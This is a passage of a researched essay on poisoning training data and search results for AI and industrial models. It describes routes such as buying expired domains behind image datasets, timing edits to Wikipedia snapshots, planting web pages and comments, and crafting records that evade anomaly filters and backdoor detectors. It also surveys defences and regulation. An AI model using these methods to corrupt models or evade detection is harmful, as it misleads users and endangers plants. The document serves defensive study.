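Search Assist repeated a story from a false page, although Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* treats the answer as a hallucination, which usually means something the model itself invented. The second citation made the answer look better supported than it was. The answer also seems to have come from live search, since the database dates the incident to 25 June, 18 days after the supposed death, and the company fixed it with no reported retraining of the model.

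Similar confusion surrounds a stunt from February 2026. A journalist published a web page with the invented claim that he was exceptionally good at eating hot dogs, and in less than a day several chatbots were repeating it to users. Schneier (2026) discussed the stunt under the title *Poisoning AI Training Data*, but the chatbots almost certainly found the page by searching, since the claim spread too quickly to have come from training. The topic was also a complete data void, because nobody else had written about the journalist's hot dog eating.

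Commercial groups have a more lasting motive. In *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, Koebler (2026) reported that companies selling peptides had spammed a Reddit forum for "biohackers" to influence AI answers. A false answer about a substance people inject or swallow could do more damage than a joke about rabies, and unlike the joke, it may sound plausible.

Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, tries to make AI companies' web crawlers collect text that will damage the models trained on it. Futurism repeated a source's claim that the project's members work for major American AI companies. There is no public evidence that a developer has trained on the project's text or that a model has become worse because of it, though a developer would have good reason not to announce either.

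### What it costs to get into a training set

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) measured how hard it would be to deliberately place false records in a large training set, which none of these incidents shows. They did this without poisoning any data.

Many image collections are lists of web addresses with captions, and users must download the images from the original sites. Some of those sites no longer exist, and anyone can buy their expired domain names and put new images at the old addresses. People who later download the collection then get different images from the ones its compiler saw. Carlini and colleagues calculated that controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, each of which has hundreds of millions of images, would have cost $60.

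Researchers bought a few expired domains for each of ten image collections and recorded who requested the images, returning only an error message. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. On their own computers, they also trained a model on a version of LAION-400M with 1,000 altered images, 0.00025% of the total. In 60% of attempts, the model gave a chosen image the wrong label they intended.

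Their second method targets the periodic copies of Wikipedia that developers usually train on instead of the live site. The copying program goes through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can work out roughly when it will reach a given article and insert a false statement just before then. Editors may remove the statement minutes later, but it stays in the copy.

Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already used the first method. They searched two collections for domains that had changed both owner and images, and found no malicious case. In one collection, a single domain fitted the pattern, but it belonged to a speculator who had replaced the images with an advertisement. The search provides better evidence of absence than most, because the researchers knew what traces the attack would leave and could check public data for them, but it covers only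 those two collections, up to 2022.

These routes are now partly closed. The publishers of six of the ten collections began supplying a digital fingerprint of each image, so that a downloader can detect a replacement. Three large collections published after the researchers' first warning lacked fingerprints. Two older collections had them, but most downloading programs ignored them. The check also rejects images with harmless changes, such as resizing, and it cannot detect an image that was already false when the publisher recorded it. The researchers informed Wikipedia of its weakness and recommended copying its articles in random order or waiting for trusted editors to review changes.

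Public comment sections offer another route. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment on a random web page would reach a training set. They inserted false comments into stored copies of pages, not into live websites, and ran the copies through a standard set of filters. The estimate is a product of three shares:

3.4% of pages have comments × 71.9% of comments survive text extraction × 5.5% of those pages pass the filters = 0.13%

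In an earlier experiment, 250 documents were enough for a simple backdoor. To get that many into the training set, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages or, by the same figures, about 6,300 pages with comment sections. The estimate assumes that the attacker can post in every comment section, but many sites require an account or have moderators who delete spam.

Planting text through advertisements failed completely, because their text does not appear in the part of the page that crawlers store. DFRLab found the same obstacle in a real operation, in which a group of Chinese propaganda sites used scripts to load their articles. Common Crawl does not run those scripts, so its archive contained only empty pages. Whether planted text reaches a model can therefore depend on web design details that the people planting it may never have considered.

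### No public case in industrial control

There appears to be no confirmed public case of anyone deliberately poisoning a model that controls or monitors an industrial plant. The experiments on SWaT, the robot cars and the simulated reactors are the only direct evidence of what such an attack would do.

This absence offers little reassurance, because attackers design backdoors and poisoned detectors to go unnoticed. Even after an accident, a wrongly set valve looks much the same whether the cause was a bad sensor, poor tuning or a falsified log. To tell these causes apart, investigators would need the training data from before the accident and some protected data to compare it with. The plant's owner might also prefer not to publish the investigators' findings. Outsiders cannot search private plant logs as Carlini and colleagues searched public image collections.

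Suppose that one attack in twenty is both recognised and made public. Twenty attacks would then leave no public trace with probability

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

So a record with no cases is compatible with a few dozen attacks, but hardly with several hundred, since the chance that all of them would go unreported is less than one in ten thousand. If the true share of attacks that get reported is one in a hundred, there is a 37% chance that even 100 attacks would all go unreported. Nobody knows the true share. The record may also be empty because attackers have easier ways to harm a plant, such as falsifying a live reading, which doesn't require tampering with a model's training.

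### What practitioners report

Surveys can uncover incidents that companies never publish, but only those the companies noticed. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), a team based largely at Microsoft, interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*. Poisoning ranked first when they asked which attack on machine learning would affect the organisation most. Twenty-five of the 28 said they lacked the right tools to protect their models.

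The answers show how much poisoning worried companies, not how often it happened. Kumar and colleagues suggest that companies worried about it partly because Tay was so famous, and one financial company mentioned Tay. But Tay may not have been a case of poisoning if it only repeated what users typed. The sample is also small, and organisations that agree to discuss their security with outside researchers are probably more interested in the subject than most.

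For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 139 practitioners about their worries and their experience. Some reported attacks on systems in use, so the threat to machine learning in general is not purely theoretical. Respondents who already knew about machine-learning security judged the threats differently from those who did not. A survey that attracts people who know the subject will therefore produce different assessments of the danger from one that reaches ordinary plant engineers, even if both groups have had the same number of incidents.

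A later survey of 271 practitioners by Grosse and colleagues, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), compared the access that researchers assume attackers have with the access that real systems allow. Every type of attack it considered was possible somewhere in practice, but research often assumed that the attacker had information that outsiders seldom get. The same objection applies to several of the controller experiments, but much less to planted web pages, for which an attacker needs only a subject that nobody else has written about.

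## Tests of remedies

Most of the organisations that Kumar's team interviewed in 2020 said they lacked the tools to protect their models. Researchers have since built and tested many such tools. Each relies on information that the records do not contain, and fails when that information is wrong. The least demanding tools require only that false records look unusual. Others depend on a limit on the number of false records, a protected part of the log, a law of physics, or a safety device that works without the model.

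### Filters for unusual records

A filter scores each training record by how unusual it is, and the engineer removes the highest-scoring records before training. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five kinds of score. Two measure how far a record lies from the centre of its class. The other three measure the record's distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour, how much of the record cannot be reconstructed from the main patterns in the data, and how badly a model trained on all the data fits the record.

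Koh and colleagues first tried earlier attacks, which had not been designed to evade filters, and all of them failed. They then designed attacks that could get past all five filters. The neighbour score is the easiest to defeat. Six identical false records each have five neighbours at distance zero, so all six get the lowest possible score. A lone true record of an emergency gets a high score because it has no close neighbours. To pass the scores based on class centres, the attacker places false records just inside the permitted distance. To pass the score based on fit, the attacker first decides which faulty model the training should produce, then chooses false records that this model fits well.

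False records amounting to 3% of the clean data raised the error rate of a spam filter from 3% to 24% and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%. This is close to a worst case, because the attacker knew the clean data, the training method and the test data, and the models were simple linear ones. Koh and colleagues still consider filters that screen training data well suited to errors that arise independently of each other, such as random noise. A plant could therefore use them against a gauge that occasionally spikes, but not against an attacker who coordinates false records.

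*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Madry, 2018) introduced a filter for backdoors. It trains a network on all the data, including any false records. For each class, it takes the network's internal description of every example, a long list of numbers, and subtracts the class average. It finds the direction in which the remainders vary most and removes the examples furthest along it. If the network has learned a trigger, the poisoned examples should differ from the rest of their class in that direction. In the original experiments, the filter removed many, and often all, of the poisoned examples. After retraining, the error rate on images with the trigger was within 1% of that of a network trained on clean data.

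A year later, *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the filter against poisoned images that the network represented much like clean ones. The researchers even told the filter which class to search. From 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, it picked out 135. A random choice of 135 would have caught about 17 poisoned images, but the filter caught none in most tests and almost half in its best. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) attributes failures of this kind to the assumption that poisoned examples lie far from clean ones.

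Engineers have few other warnings. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the filter to models of computer code. Every attack succeeded completely with as little as 1% of the data poisoned, and a developer comparing the resulting models might even have preferred the poisoned one.

### Cleaning the data of alarm models

The problem is simpler for normal-only detectors, because any abnormal record in their training data is a mistake. Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026), in *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, look for such records by tracking how accurately an autoencoder rebuilds each record over the first ten rounds of training. This accuracy tends to change more erratically for abnormal records, so they remove the records with unusual fluctuations and train the real detector on the rest. An engineer does not need to know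 the contamination rate to use this method.

Across ten datasets and eight types of detector, cleaning raised the F1-score by 11.2% on average, but the gains were very uneven. LOF, which compares a record with its neighbours, improved from 0.16 to 0.70 on heart recordings and from 0.18 to 0.76 on one set of network traffic. These large gains are consistent with the experiments on SWaT, where LOF was among the detectors that contamination damaged most. A plain autoencoder's average score did not change on five of the ten datasets. The contaminating records were ordinary anomalies from the same datasets, so the tests do not show how well the method would work against an attacker who knew about it.

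Cleaning worked less well once more than about 23% of the records were abnormal. It also removed some good records, even from uncontaminated data. Masakuna and colleagues acknowledge that rare cases may carry useful information, but they treat all unusual training records as harmful noise. They aim to keep at least 90% of the good records. If a plant spends 0.2% of its time starting up, cleaning could remove every start-up record and still meet that target. The plant's detector might then raise a false alarm at every start-up, and operators might learn to ignore the detector.

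Another method averages the scores of several detectors. In *Leveraging Learning Bias for Noisy Anomaly Detection*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) split photographs of factory products into five sets, trained a detector on each, and used all five to score every photograph for abnormality. Sound products look alike, so each detector gives low scores even to those from the other four sets. Defects vary, so a defect in one set usually gets high scores from the detectors trained on the others. The researchers kept the 40% of photographs with the lowest average scores and trained the final detector on them.

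The table shows how often a detector scored a randomly chosen defective product above a randomly chosen sound one. SoftPatch is an older method that discards suspicious parts of images instead of whole images.

| Share of defective products in training | Five-way comparison | SoftPatch |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.4% | 91.4% |
| 10% | 91.5% | 90.9% |
| 20% | 89.8% | 90.5% |
| 40% | 87.0% | 89.3% |

Zhang and colleagues explain that the comparison works best when defects are few and varied. One drifting sensor produces many similar false readings, which would appear in all five sets, so all five detectors would learn to treat them as normal. Discarding 60% of the data is also easier for a factory with thousands of photographs of the same part than for a plant with a few records of each unusual state.

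A few reliable examples can help more than a better filter. In *Multi-Cue Anomaly Detection and Localization under Data Contamination*, Das and Bhuyan (2026) gave their detector ten labelled photographs of real defects for each type of product. With 20% contamination, it scored a defective product as more anomalous than a sound one in 92.9% of pairs, compared with 87.3% for the method it builds on and 68.8% for PatchCore, a widely used detector. The new method also combines several kinds of score, so the labelled examples may not explain the whole gain. The contaminating images were noisy copies of defects from the test set, so the near-copy problem that may have affected the SWaT results could also have exaggerated the other detectors' losses.

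Das and Bhuyan also reduce the weight of records that the model fits badly, because these are more likely to be false. Distributionally robust training increases the weight of such records to protect rare groups. A badly fitted record may be either a mistake or a true emergency, and each method handles only one of these correctly because it treats both the same way. The ten labelled defects help because somebody has checked them.

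### Separate models and a vote

Voting among models requires only a limit on the number of false records, with no assumption about what they look like. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into separate parts, trains one model on each, and takes the answer that gets the most votes. A fixed calculation on each record's content assigns it to a part, so adding or deleting one record changes one part and at most one vote.

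Suppose nine models decide whether to shut a valve, and eight vote "shut" and one "open". Three false records can change at most three votes:

8 to 1 → 7 to 2 → 6 to 3 → 5 to 4

The answer is still "shut", whatever the records contain and however cleverly the attacker chose them. A fourth could reverse it. In general, and leaving ties aside, the answer is safe against

(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) ÷ 2

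added or deleted records, rounded down. Altering an existing record counts as two changes, because it removes one version and adds another, which may join a different part. The guarantee covers backdoors too, provided that the trigger could not mislead the models without any poisoning, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes.

Splitting the data among models lowers their accuracy, since each learns from only a fraction of it. Levine and Feizi trained 1,200 models on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. The models were right 77% of the time individually and 95.9% of the time by vote. For half of the test images, adding or deleting up to 448 training images provably could not change the vote. The guarantees were much weaker on harder tasks. On 50,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles, a vote of 50 models was right 70.2% of the time,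 with a typical guarantee of nine images, or 0.018% of the training set.

Adding more models can weaken the guarantee as well as the accuracy. On German traffic signs, increasing the number of models from 50 to 100 cut accuracy from 89.2% to 55.9% and the typical guarantee from 20 images to four. The dataset has about 900 images of each type of sign, so each of the 100 models had only about nine of each type to learn from.

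Emergencies have even fewer records. In the earlier example, a log of 100,000 records contains 200 true overflows. Suppose a model trained on at least one overflow record learns to shut the valve, and a model trained on none leaves it open. If the overflow records are spread at random among the models and a tie counts as "shut", the vote during an overflow is roughly as follows.

| Number of models | Votes for "shut" | Votes for "open" | False records the vote can withstand |
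|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 49 | 1 | 24 |
| 120 | 97 | 23 | 37 |
| 200 | 126 | 74 | 26 |
| 1,000 | 181 | 819 | none, since the answer is already wrong |

With 1,000 models, a unanimous routine decision is safe against 500 false records, but the vote gets overflows wrong even without an attack. An engineer who chose the number of models by the average guarantee could therefore leave emergencies unprotected. For overflows, even the best setting in the table withstands only 37 false records. The median of all the overflow records would withstand 199, but it requires a model that can treat overflows separately, whereas voting works with any type of model.

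Wang and colleagues show that if their conjecture is true and the individual models learn as efficiently as possible, no defence can improve on the vote by more than a constant factor. Strengthening the vote then requires models that need fewer examples. They did this by also training each model on altered copies of its images. This doubled the guarantee on the photographs and tripled it on the traffic signs, with no loss of accuracy.

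Knowing which part of a record is reliable helps even more. If an attacker can change labels but not images, every model can safely learn what things generally look like from all the images and use only its own share of the labels. With this method, Levine and Feizi raised the typical guarantee on the photographs from nine changes to 392, and accuracy from 70.2% to 89.0%. A plant could benefit in the same way if it kept its sensor readings in protected storage, so that only the labels staff added later were in doubt.

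### Rebuilding a falsified log

Protected data can also help an operator repair the rest of the log. *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* proposes a method for this, Secure DeePC, which builds on a direct data-driven controller called DeePC. At each moment, DeePC looks for a mixture of past stretches of the log that matches the latest readings, and uses that mixture to predict what each possible series of inputs would do.

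Secure DeePC works in four steps.

1. The controller runs on the protected logs alone. It ignores the unprotected sensors, along with any limits on their readings.
2. It adds a small random signal to its inputs, so that the plant moves in enough different ways to reveal how its sensors relate to each other.
3. From live readings, it works out how each unprotected sensor depends on recent inputs and protected readings. It applies this relation to the old protected logs to calculate what the unprotected sensors must have shown.
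4. It replaces the unprotected logs with the calculated values and returns to full control, with every limit in force.

Plant B from the earlier example shows why the third step works. Its true pressure is three times the temperature, but an attacker has changed the logged pressure to twice the temperature. Live readings reveal the true relation, which gives pressures of 30, 60 and 90 for the logged temperatures of 10, 20 and 30. The log shows pressures of 20, 40 and 60, so the attacker subtracted 10, 20 and 30.

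In the pendulum simulation described earlier, Secure DeePC slightly exceeded the speed limit while it was ignoring the speed log. After rebuilding the log, it followed its target and stayed within every limit. According to the paper's formula, the random signal needs at most 39 time steps, or about four seconds in this simulation, to produce enough variety.

Without clean live readings, the controller learns a false relation and rebuilds a false log. The protected sensors must also be enough to determine the state of the whole system. The simulation had no noise, so a random force of at most 0.0001 was enough to reveal the relation exactly, when the limit on the force was 5. In a real plant, noise would probably hide such a small signal, and a larger one would disturb production. The paper leaves noisy systems to future work.

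Secure DeePC learns the relation between sensors from small movements around the current state, then applies it to the whole log. This is correct for a linear system, but in a real plant the relation may change in an emergency, for instance when a liquid starts to boil. The calculated values would then be least reliable for the emergency records, and the method could replace true readings with false ones.

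### Balancing the flows

Physical laws can supply the missing knowledge without any protected data. Engineers have long used data reconciliation, which adjusts readings as little as possible to make them obey a law such as the conservation of mass.

Suppose a pipe splits into two. The true flows are 100 before the split and 64 and 36 after it, but the third meter is faulty and reads 30. The imbalance is

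100 − 64 − 30 = 6

If reconciliation treats the three meters as equally accurate, it minimizes the total of the squared adjustments by spreading the imbalance evenly. It lowers the first reading by 2 and raises each of the others by 2, which gives 98, 66 and 32. These figures balance, but all three are wrong, because the method has corrected only a third of the faulty meter's error and added errors to two accurate readings.

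Engineers therefore test for a large error before reconciling. If each meter is typically off by 1, random errors produce a typical imbalance of √3, or about 1.7. An imbalance of 6 is 3.5 times as large, so at least one meter is probably faulty. But the equation does not show which, because the first reading could be 6 too high or either of the others 6 too low. All three meters could also be right if there is a leak of 6 at the junction, and reconciliation would then hide a real emergency.

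A second meter on the third pipe would help identify the fault. If it read 36, the first meter on that pipe would be wrong. If it read 30, the likely explanation would be a leak or a wrong reading from one of the other two pipes. The physical law shows that something is wrong, but finding out what takes more instruments. Matching changes to two readings would still go unnoticed, as in the attacks on electricity grids.

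### Physics with a learned correction

Hybrid models use physical laws to make predictions, not only to check readings. In *Combining physics-based and data-driven techniques for reliable hybrid analysis and modeling*, Blakseth, Rasheed and colleagues (2022) started from an equation that describes part of a system and trained a neural network to correct for the rest. They tested this on simulated heat flow through a surface with an unknown heat source. The hybrid predicted more accurately than either the equation or a neural network alone, including in situations unlike its training data.

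They also proved that for linear equations, whatever error the physical model contains, some correction makes its solution exactly right. The proof simply takes the true solution, calculates by how much it violates the imperfect equation, and uses that amount as the correction. The same calculation works for a false solution. Take the tank from the beginning, where the flows imply growth of 0.7 cubic metres an hour and a stuck sensor reports none:

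0.7 (physics) − 0.7 (learned correction) = 0

The hybrid now matches the stuck sensor, so the conservation law has not protected the model. However, an engineer can inspect the correction, which is an advantage over a purely data-driven model. A correction of −0.7 would mean that 0.7 cubic metres of water disappear every hour, and somebody can check for a leak. Blakseth and colleagues likewise argue that a correction with a physical meaning makes the model easier to check, but they did not train their model on false records.

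The physical part of a model may also be wrong. Kuang and Lin (2024), in *Structural Constraints for Physics-augmented Learning*, warn that a powerful learned part can hide the error by compensating for it on the training data. They propose requiring that the learned part be unable to imitate the physical part, and that adding the learned part not change the best estimate of any physical quantity, such as friction.

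They demonstrated this with a simulated pendulum. The usual simplified equation assumes that the force pulling the pendulum back is proportional to its angle, which is nearly true for small swings. With a moderate push, the equation's error on new data was 12.5%, and adding the learned part cut it to 6.3%. With a push two and a half times as hard, the equation and the hybrid both had errors close to 90%.

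Kuang and Lin regard the second result as a success because the hybrid failed visibly when its physics no longer applied. An unrestricted learned part might have fitted the large swings in the training data and hidden the problem. In a plant, a large swing would be an abnormal condition. Engineers often simplify equations around routine operation, so the physics in a hybrid model may be least accurate in an emergency. A visible failure gives operators a reason to switch the model off, but they still need another way to control the plant.

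### Signed records and human review

Some remedies protect the records before they reach the model. A device can add a digital signature to each reading when it takes it, so that anyone can detect a later change. With signatures on all three logs in the pendulum simulation, the attack on the speed log would have been obvious. But signatures don't reveal a drifting sensor, because its false readings are signed too. The paper on Secure DeePC says that protecting every sensor and data store is often too expensive, so it assumes partial protection.

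People can also review the data before each retraining. Masakuna and colleagues suggest this for the records that their method flags, and Koh and colleagues point out that a false record which passes an automatic filter may still look odd to an expert. But review can take a lot of work. If a filter flags 10% of a log of 100,000 records and each flagged record takes a minute to check, the review takes about 167 hours. Checking every record labelled as an overflow, including 200 false ones, would take less than seven hours and cover the records that matter most in an overflow. Overflows that somebody had labelled as routine would need a separate search.

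Reviewers also need something to compare the records with, because neither a person nor a computer can tell plants A and B apart from their logs alone. Maintenance reports, laboratory samples and the memories of the operators on duty can all show that a log is wrong, provided they do not come from the same false source.

### Safety systems that ignore the model

An independent safety system limits the consequences if the model is wrong. For example, a float switch can close the inlet of a tank when the water level reaches 90%, whatever command the controller sends. The switch has no learned component, so nobody can poison it through the training data. The safety system must have its own sensor and its own way to close the inlet, and the controller must be unable to override it. The laser scanner on the wheeled robot described earlier did not meet these conditions, because its readings went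 into the poisoned network.

Such a switch also provides evidence for checking the training labels. If it closed the inlet at three in the morning and that hour is logged as routine, the log is wrong. Engineers can store a list of the switch's activations as protected data and compare it with the labels before each retraining.

The protection covers only dangers that somebody foresaw and could express as a fixed limit. A float switch stops an overflow, but it doesn't stop a controller from slowly adding too much of a chemical while every reading stays within its limits. A fixed limit that keeps a language model from giving false medical advice is even harder to set, though a developer can require a person's approval before an agent runs certain commands.

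The controller experiments described earlier mostly left out independent safety systems, so they offer little evidence of how much harm such systems would prevent. The case for these systems rests on engineering experience with other kinds of failure. Relying on that experience is reasonable, since a switch reacts to the water level regardless of why the valve is open. But an attacker who knows about the switch might disable it first or choose a kind of harm it does not cover.

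### Official guidance and law

NIST's 2025 report on attacks against machine learning is voluntary guidance. Its remedies for poisoning include cleaning the training data and changing the training method, for instance by having several models vote. It also warns that existing defences have limits.

*AI Data Security* (2025), from the US National Security Agency, CISA and partner agencies in several countries, focuses on the records themselves. It advises organisations to choose reliable sources, track where data came from, use cryptographic checks to detect changes, and digitally sign each trusted revision. These measures would have exposed the altered pendulum log, but not a plugged pressure tap. The agencies also recommend checking the data for anomalies before training, a method with the weaknesses that Koh and colleagues demonstrated.

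CISA's guidance on AI in industrial plants, also from 2025, focuses more on handling model failures. It advises operators to keep people responsible for decisions and to set up failsafe procedures so that a faulty model does not endanger the plant. This advice applies equally to planted and accidental errors because it does not depend on finding the false records.

The European Union's AI Act goes further because it is binding. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, their developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data. The article also covers faults and errors that arise without an attacker, and mentions backup and failsafe plans as one way to deal with them. Developers of systems that keep learning in use must reduce the risk that biased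 outputs influence later inputs, which is one of the dangers of online retraining.

Article 15 does not set a maximum contamination rate or missed-detection rate. Developers must state their system's accuracy in its instructions, but a model that fails in every emergency can still have high overall accuracy. The law would be more effective for abnormal conditions if its accompanying technical standards required separate accuracy figures for those conditions.

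These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery. The Act does not count a detector that serves only cybersecurity as a safety component, so Article 15 may not cover a water company's attack detector even if it covers the controller beside it.
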